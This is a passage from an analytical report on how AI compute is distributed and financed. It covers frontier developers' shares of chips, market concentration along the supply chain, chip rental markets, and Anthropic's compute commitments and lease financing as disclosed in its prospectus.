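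The two percentages are largely guesswork. DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI. The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs also relies on guesswork, because Meta does not publish how it divides its chips between AI development and the rest of its business. SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips in Colossus 1 and 2, the Tennessee data centres that held nearly all of it. The documentation gives SpaceXAI a median of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the figure in the table.

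### Where the rest of the compute goes

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips by then, but some were still in warehouses or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that a chip typically starts work three months after its sale, which leaves about 16 million H100e in operation. The five developers would then have used 38% of the world's working AI compute. If the delay were six months, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five developers' share would probably have been just under half. This allows for lower estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which depend on how many of their parents' chips were running.

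The share is not higher partly because Google and Meta have other profitable uses for their chips. About half of Meta's compute probably ran recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and advertisements each user sees. These systems now use large models of the same general type as chatbots, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Google has similar systems, as well as search, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

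According to Epoch AI, smaller language model developers and companies that run open-weight models probably use some of the remaining compute. So do AI systems that generate images and video, control robots or support research in biology. Epoch AI does not know how much compute each of these uses takes. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training, mostly for self-driving software.

Microsoft uses some of the remainder to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. This compute may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for these chips or appear to control them. Epoch does include the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their customers in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be wider if Epoch treated both the same way.

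### How concentrated is compute?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gives very different answers depending on whether the five developers' compute is compared with their own total or with the world's:

| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Squared | Share of 16 million H100e | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
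| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | about 2,200 | 38% | about 330 |

The first total is above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800, but the total for any group of five companies would be, because the lowest possible score is 2,000, when all five are the same size. At 2,200, the five have fairly similar amounts of compute, which is more a sign of rivalry than of dominance.

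The second total is too low because it leaves out all other users of AI chips. It also treats DeepMind as separate from the rest of Google, although a competition agency would normally count them together. Adding the chips that Google and Meta use for their other products raises the index to a little over 500. If no other user was larger than SpaceXAI, the full index would be below 800. If only 12 million H100e were running, these figures would be higher, but still below 1,800.

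A market should include the alternatives a buyer could realistically turn to, so the right boundary depends on what the buyer wants. For someone who wants compute, a chip that now recommends videos is a possible alternative, because its owner could use it for something else. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from a competing frontier developer. For someone who wants a frontier model, Meta's recommender systems are not an alternative, and the narrower boundary makes more sense. Even then, the list should include any other developer whose model customers would accept, such as a Chinese one, and compare developers by sales instead of chips.

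The index for ownership of AI chips is roughly between 1,150 and 1,500. Google's share of about 25% adds 625, and Meta's of about 10% adds 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold about 36% between them, and because none of them owns more than Google, the total stays within that range however they divide it. Worldwide, ownership is therefore clearly more concentrated than use, though still below the agencies' threshold. This fits the idea that the argument for dominance is stronger for hyperscalers than for developers.

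### Could two developers end up using most of it?

The developers' share may rise. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. Both have had the money to continue, at least in the short run. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

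Epoch AI illustrates what could follow with a deliberately simple projection. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They then grow a third faster than the world, and their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles after ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about two and a half years. The following table sets the world's compute at 100 in the first year and assumes that no chips wear out:

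| Year | World compute | The two developers | Their share of all compute | Their share of the year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

It is hard to believe that the trend could run for five years. By then, as the last column shows, two companies would be taking 95% of all new compute, leaving 5% for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. Google and Meta make too much money from their own uses of AI to give up their chips cheaply, and both are trying to build better models themselves.

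If the world produced chips faster, the two developers could keep growing without squeezing out everyone else, but paying for the chips would soon become difficult. Total capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, and was using up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the leading developers used most of the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even though chips get cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI believes this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in the developers' compute would have to slow, though their models could still improve as chips got better and researchers found more efficient methods.

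The projection is also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Epoch AI has since found that the world's compute grew about 2.6-fold in a year, less than the threefold growth assumed in the projection. If the two developers still quadrupled their compute every year, their share would double in 1.6 years. If they slowed to threefold growth, it would take almost five. OpenAI's forecast implies that its data-centre power will grow about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, after tripling in each of the two previous years. More efficient chips would make its compute grow faster than its power. The two leaders' share seems likely to grow over the next year or two, but there is little basis for predicting where it would stop.

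### Which countries have the compute?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The estimates for China range from about 5% to 11% because they measure different things. Epoch AI's ownership count, which gives just over 5%, leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and would raise China's share to around 8%. Measured by electrical power instead of computing speed, China's share is about 11%, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. Federal Reserve (2026) treats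 China's known capacity as a lower bound because little information about its data centres is public.

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast puts the capacity of Europe's AI data centres at about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. This tenfold increase would still leave Europe's share only slightly above 5%, because other regions are building too. The forecast includes projects that companies have only announced, some of which may never be built.

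These regional figures mostly describe where the chips are. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so a chip in Sweden or France may belong to an American company. A European government could regulate or tax the data centre, but the owner would usually decide who rents the chips.

### The gap between universities and industry

Universities used to have a much larger share of the world's most powerful AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share of the total performance of large AI chip clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Universities and governments had most of the rest. These percentages are rough because the data covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Companies' true share may well be larger, since they usually have more reason than public institutions to keep their machines secret.

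Cost explains much of the change, because few public budgets could keep up with the growth in training compute for long. A university with 1,000 H100 chips, a large purchase for most departments, would have about 1/1,700 of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Its researchers could study open-weight models and train small ones, but they could work on a frontier model only if a company gave them access.

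## Which suppliers decide who gets chips, memory and power?

Companies that want hundreds of thousands of AI chips can't always get them, however much money they have. Each chip goes through a series of factories, and at some steps a single company does nearly all the work. In 2026, memory makers, chip packagers and cloud companies had more orders than they could fill, so they had to decide which customers to serve. They mostly favoured large customers that committed early and for several years. But suppliers also have reasons to want many customers, and Nvidia has helped some smaller cloud companies grow.

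### From lithography to the data centre

Manufacturing an AI chip begins with printing its circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced circuits require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print fine patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that makes EUV lithography machines. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI.

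The resulting processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all of it. TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which can't run them until it has enough electricity.

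A shortage at any step of making AI chips delays the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. If they had needed more processors, they could have tried to outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But they had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity.

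TSMC has added CoWoS packaging capacity quickly. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Demand has kept pace. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the shortage had spread to TSMC's most advanced fabrication processes, and that Nvidia and Apple remained the dominant customers.

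TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, though it has not confirmed this. Customers that want more wafers than their original allocation might have to pay a further premium. That would favour companies that reserved a lot of capacity before the shortage, while newcomers would pay the premium on most of what they bought.

### How concentrated is each step?

Akimitsu compares the steps by their Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using market data available in July 2026:

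| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud services | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Market data often lists the largest firms and groups the rest as "other". Akimitsu includes this remainder in the size of the market but adds nothing for it to the index, as if it consisted of countless tiny firms. TSMC's 90% share of packaging therefore gives a score of 90², or 8,100. If a single rival had the other 10%, the score would be 8,200. Each score is therefore a lower bound if the shares are right.

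Three companies share the whole market for high-bandwidth memory, so its Herfindahl-Hirschman index can be calculated exactly. A split of 57, 22 and 21% would give 4,174. SK hynix's share may have fallen since then to almost half, according to data from the bank Nomura reported in The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). If Samsung and Micron divided the rest equally, the index would be around 3,700. With only three sellers it can't fall below 3,333, still far above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

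For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%. The rule he applies to packaging would give a concentration index of about 7,400. However, the share probably excludes chips that companies design for their own use. Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so no other designer can have had 86% of the total.

The figure for models is the weakest because it comes entirely from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT in OpenAI's app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models received about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. That share is hard to reconcile with the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it suggests that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model. The lower-bound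 convention doesn't correct for unusual customers, so the true index for models could be well above 1,150.

Akimitsu calls both the model figure and the cloud services figure proxies. The cloud figure uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity, but it is less of a concern than the model figure because AI chip ownership gives a similar index.

He also extends the comparison to minerals. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces 99% of it. This index measures concentration by country, whereas those in the table measure it by company. Models also look much more concentrated by country. Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 data and American ones 41%, which gives an index of about 4,000. Part of the steep rise from models to minerals therefore comes from switching from companies to countries, but this doesn't affect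 the order within the table.

A concentrated supplier can do harm by raising its price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on how much of the product's cost the input accounts for:

rise in the product's cost ≈ input's share of cost × rise in the input's price

If gallium accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive. But an export ban could stop production, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the main danger from such suppliers is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

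That conclusion does not apply to memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. At that share, doubling memory prices would raise component costs by 63%. The price of a finished chip would rise by less, because it also covers design and profit. But a small cloud company would find the increase harder to absorb than a hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or retail business.

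### Who gets memory in a shortage?

SK hynix said in October 2026 that demand for its high-bandwidth memory was twice what it could supply. Its operating profit for July to September was 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), more than seven times that of a year earlier and 80% of its revenue (SK hynix, 2026). Even a competitive industry can earn such margins for a while if demand grows faster than factory capacity, so the profits don't prove that SK hynix's market power will last. The company expects the shortage to continue through 2030, although forecasts of scarcity also help a memory maker's share price.

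SK hynix called its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes sales it is still negotiating, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It has these agreements with 14 customers, including leading cloud companies, for terms of up to five years. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly also seeking long contracts with SK hynix and Samsung, in some cases until 2035.

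Other memory makers are doing the same. Samsung plans to sell 60 to 70% of its memory capacity under long-term contracts, about a quarter of which include advance payment, according to *내년 메모리 물량 동났다"…선수금 내걸고 확보 전쟁* (서, 2026). *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes AI and cloud companies signing three- to five-year contracts.

Memory makers like these contracts because a new factory takes years to build and may open just as a shortage ends. A customer that commits to buying for five years and pays part of the money in advance takes on some of that risk. Google can be fairly confident that it will need memory in 2030, and if one project fails, it can use the memory in another. A start-up may not know what it will be selling by then. It also has to raise the advance payment from investors, who might prefer that it spend the money on researchers.

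The need to order early also favours experienced buyers. The industry treats July and August as the time to secure the following year's memory. By August 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had allocated almost all their 2027 output of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. An industry source said some manufacturers didn't know about this deadline. Those that knew avoided mentioning it in public, because more bidders would mean smaller allocations.

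### Renting chips

Chip rents have also risen sharply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 the price was 60% higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. That implies about $2.72, close to the $2.74 in a transaction index cited by EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

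Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, though rents for a chip launched in 2022 would normally be falling. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm a16z found rents for Nvidia's newer B200 had risen 120% since January 2026, compared with 35% for the H100. SemiAnalysis arranges rental deals and sells price data, and a16z invests in technology companies, so neither is neutral, but the measures all show that rents have risen.

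Small developers may find a cloud provider's terms harder to meet than its prices. Renting eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each costs about $165,000 a year. But Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reports that Microsoft requires customers who want Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to rent at least 1,000 for a year. That would cost $20.6 million even at the H100's price, and Blackwell chips are more expensive. Microsoft also gives priority to the roughly 1,000 customers that spend the most on its cloud services.

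Big developers have an even greater advantage in the longest contracts. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year rentals, often taking tens of thousands of chips at once. Smaller developers have also begun to seek contracts longer than four years and to agree to pay more than 20% in advance, which is over a year's rent on a five-year contract. A cloud company can use a long contract with a reliable tenant to borrow money for the data centre, which gives it another reason to prefer large developers.

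Hyperscalers sometimes make these deals possible by renting chips from a smaller cloud company and renting them on to an AI lab. Banks lend to the cloud company at lower interest rates because the hyperscaler has promised to pay the rent, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the income. The lab gets chips, but its access depends on the hyperscaler, which has its own interests.

Large developers also reduce the supply for everyone else by keeping the chips they already have. They renewed their H100 contracts when these ended in early 2026, so few of these older chips returned to the market. Some organisations appear to be hoarding capacity. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, found that 95% of the capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle. Its customers may not be typical, but Microsoft sees idle servers as enough of a problem to withdraw access from customers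 who leave them unused for a few hours.

Start-ups that can pay for compute still have to wait for it. An investor quoted in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) says free cloud credits make compute affordable for young Indian companies in their first year. Committing for three years improves these companies' chances of getting capacity, but they can't forecast demand that far ahead. Deliveries take three to four months, so an engineering team can lose a quarter waiting.

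### Chips that Google and Amazon design themselves

Google and Amazon now depend less on Nvidia because they design their own chips. Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. By designing its own chips, a company avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them and can negotiate from a stronger position over the chips it still buys from Nvidia.

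Only a company that needs a great many chips can recover the cost of designing one. Suppose a design costs $1 billion and saves $10,000 per chip, so the company breaks even at 100,000 chips. A company that needs a million chips would save $9 billion after paying for the design, while a start-up that needs 5,000 would recover only $50 million of the $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 to 13 billion on TPUs in 2025, so it can spread the design cost over very large orders.

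Smaller companies benefit indirectly, because Google and Amazon rent out their in-house chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at Amazon's data centre in Indiana. In-house chips give developers an alternative to Nvidia, but the hyperscalers that supply them also build competing models.

TPUs and Trainium chips need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips. One industry analyst claimed that Google had to keep buying large numbers of Nvidia chips because it could not get enough TPUs. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of high-end AI chips in 2027, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES also forecasts that Broadcom and MediaTek, both partners of Google, will need 393,000 CoWoS wafers that year, 18% of the total.

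Large designers can also turn to a second packaging supplier. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use Intel's packaging for some Trainium chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to adopt it for a new TPU in 2028. If Intel's method works well, TSMC will have a serious competitor in packaging. Amazon and Google would be among the first to benefit, since they can afford to adapt a chip to another supplier.

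### Waiting for the grid

Data centres need power, and new connections to the grid are slow. Akimitsu cites a 2024 study that found a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008. Plants with a total capacity of roughly 2,600 gigawatts were in the queue. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. These figures don't measure how long a data centre waits, but they help explain why a utility may be unable to serve a large new customer soon, even one willing to pay.

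A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of US electricity generation in 2025, but it needs all of that power in one place. Akimitsu gives no index for electricity because connection times, rather than any company's market share, limit new data centres. At any given site, though, the developer usually has to deal with a single local grid operator, so a low national index would be a poor measure of the developer's choices.

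Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips it powers. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power then costs 14 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $2.35. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 6% to the rent, but the chip's owner loses all the rent for every hour without power. Companies that can pay for their own generators therefore have good reason to do so. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices AI demand has pushed up.

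A hyperscaler can apply for power connections at many sites and move work between them if one is late, which a start-up that relies on a single data centre can't do. Arcee's chief executive told Hindustan Times that the company, which develops open-weight models, had secured money and computing capacity from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed.

### Why suppliers want many buyers

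A supplier that sold only to hyperscalers would be in a weak position, because each could demand a discount and losing one could eliminate a large part of its sales. Nvidia has a further reason to look for other customers, since Google and Amazon use their own chips in place of some of Nvidia's. Smaller cloud companies have no chips of their own to use instead.

CoreWeave shows how far Nvidia will go to support such customers. Nvidia bought shares in the company in 2023. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a deal, initially valued at $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia until April 2032 to buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. This is a form of supplier financing, in which a seller helps a customer pay for its products. Lenders know that somebody will pay to use the chips, so CoreWeave can borrow more easily to buy them from Nvidia. With this kind of help, CoreWeave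 has probably become the world's sixth-largest owner of AI chips, although it is far smaller than any hyperscaler.

The fall in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue around the end of 2025 fits this strategy. SK hynix also went from ten long-term customers to 14 in one quarter. But 14 is still a small number, and supplier financing helps only the companies a supplier selects. CoreWeave and similar companies also carry heavy debts. Their shares were among the worst hit in October 2026, when investors began to doubt that so much spending on AI would pay off.

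Nvidia can gain many more customers while most of the new chips still run the same few developers' models. SemiAnalysis found that large cloud companies that specialise in AI would rather sign a few enormous contracts than dozens of small ones. The customers for enormous contracts are mostly the leading AI labs.

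## How much capital does a frontier developer need, and who can raise it?

The final training run of a model is probably a small part of a frontier developer's costs. The developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, salaries, the compute needed to serve customers and the capacity it will need a year or two later. For Anthropic, these costs had reached tens of billions of dollars a year by 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both raised such sums as start-ups, but much of the money came from companies that were already very large, or depended on those companies' guarantees.

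### From one training run to a year's budget

The estimates of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and $1 billion for GPT-5 cover only the compute for the final training run, and a company that raised only that much could not stay at the frontier.

Anthropic gave a much fuller picture in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how that bill divided:

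| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 5.93 | 66% |

A final training run costing $1 billion would be only about a sixth of the $5.93 billion. Outsiders can't easily work out the true proportion because Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool.

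Developers also pay salaries and other research costs besides compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion as the cost of research compute in the same six months. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the figure probably covers all research spending, including staff. If so, Anthropic spent up to $3.8 billion on research costs other than compute.

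Frontier developers' compute spending is rising quickly. Anthropic's compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly two and a half times the annualised revenue it had reached in 2025.

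A developer also must decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025, and linked the improvement to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter the figure fell to about $1.70. One bad quarter doesn't establish a trend, but a developer starts paying for new chips as soon as they arrive, even if the customers come later.

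Anthropic has used up surprisingly little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a difference of only $9.4 billion, as thezvi points out. Revenue was paying most of the running costs, so the investors' money was mainly for making very large commitments to suppliers and surviving if sales disappointed. OpenAI was in a weaker position. Its losses deepened in the same quarter that Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

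### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Some of the increase is real, because Anthropic kept signing contracts during 2026, but the totals also count different things:

| Version of the prospectus, 2026 | Total, $ billion | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported 29 September | 518 | Six partners, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
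| Public filing, 26 October | 417 | Capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 |
| Public filing, 26 October | 542–567 | The 417, plus 125–150 for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
| Amendment, 2 November | 895.4 | Purchase commitments and leases with fixed amounts |
| Later version | 900.9 | The same, updated |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) gives the amounts that make up the September total. Anthropic was due to pay Google $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, plus $161.2 billion for leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom. Together these make $413.7 billion (80% of the total), almost all of which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the compute. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI's chips, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for capacity from AMD. The Wall Street Journal's figure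 of $450 billion, also from a draft, was lower because it covered cloud contracts and left out the chip leases.

The October and November totals are harder to compare. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the $417 billion and the $542–567 billion from the first public filing, in which the table of contractual obligations was still blank. A week later Anthropic filled in the table with $320.0 billion, almost all of it purchase commitments (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026). The new total of $895.4 billion therefore included $575.4 billion from outside the table.

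The $417 billion was most likely an earlier count of this second group, which seems to consist of contracts that had not yet started. Around the end of September, Anthropic signed chip leases worth $125.2 billion, which would account for most of the growth from $417 billion to $575.4 billion. The $125–150 billion for later capacity probably corresponds to the $150–175 billion that Anthropic now expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts, which it excludes from the $895.4 billion. If so, the October range omitted the largest table in the accounts and included contracts that the November total omits, so comparing the two doesn't show that Anthropic's commitments grew by more than half in a week.

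Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date is hard to believe, because Anthropic signed its $110 billion contract with Amazon in April 2026 and its first contract with SpaceX, the parent of xAI, in May.

None of these totals is due in full soon. About $70 billion was due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. If sales stopped growing, those payments would use up all of its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries or the cloud companies' share of sales.

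The payments then get larger. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. After the first $70 billion, that leaves roughly $380 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue. This is close to the $190–200 billion it reportedly projects for 2028, but three times what it earned in the third quarter of 2026.

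Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, little more than 1% of what it has since agreed to spend. Its revenue grew by 147% in the second quarter but only by 46% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments if exponential growth continues, but could struggle if demand is nearly saturated. A shortage of compute could also have limited sales, in which case the new capacity would help.

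### Leases, guarantees and convertible notes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic has therefore begun arranging its own data centres, with partners that find the sites and power and run the buildings. It leases the chips instead of buying them.

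A lease of this kind usually involves a new company that exists only for the deal. The company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, which pays enough rent over five years to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips or renting them to someone else. Anthropic gets tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware without paying for it in advance, but it owes the rent even if it no longer needs the chips.

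The largest such deal came in October 2026, when banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the borrower must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom also guaranteed the lenders that if Anthropic defaults and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom will pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

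Suppose Anthropic defaults with $60 billion outstanding, and the chips sell for $30 billion. The guaranteed amount is 72.5% of $60 billion, or $43.5 billion, so Broadcom pays the $13.5 billion difference between that and the sale proceeds. The remaining loss of $16.5 billion falls on the lenders, starting with those who hold the junior debt.

Guarantees like this make borrowing much cheaper. In an earlier deal for about $36 billion of chips, the $31 billion that Broadcom guaranteed was to pay interest of 4.75 to 5%, while the $4.6 billion backed by Anthropic alone was to pay 8.75 to 9%, according to Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer*. A difference of four percentage points on $31 billion is more than $1.2 billion a year in interest. Without the guarantee, Anthropic might not have been able to borrow so much at any interest rate, since even its rated bonds are BB+, one step below investment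 grade.

Google also supports the same chips by promising to cover Anthropic's lease payments at five American data centres if Anthropic can't, The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* reports. Several of the companies building these data centres were recently bitcoin miners, and lenders would probably have charged them far more without Google's promise.

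Anthropic has also relied heavily on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion this way to help with the rent on the chips, about a third of the $125.2 billion due over five years. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, which is when it is most likely to need the money, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom can convert the debt into shares at 85% of their market price. A billion dollars of debt would then buy shares worth about $1.18 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

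Convertible notes also explain most of Anthropic's reported losses. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on the notes. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares that noteholders can claim become worth more. Accounting rules treat the notes as debt, so the debt grows and the increase counts as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss for the third quarter, which leaves out this charge, was $567 million.

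### Can only incumbents pay?

Anthropic started with $124 million in 2021 and raised another $580 million in 2022, according to the timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026). The company released Claude in March 2023, six months before Amazon announced its first investment. At that time, a start-up could build a competitive model with less than about $1 billion.

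That is no longer enough to keep up with the leaders. About every three weeks in the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least as much compute for training, research and internal work as those first two funding rounds could have paid for. A new developer wouldn't have to match this from the start, and would probably copy many techniques that Anthropic had to discover. But it would still have to raise billions of dollars from investors before it had much to sell.

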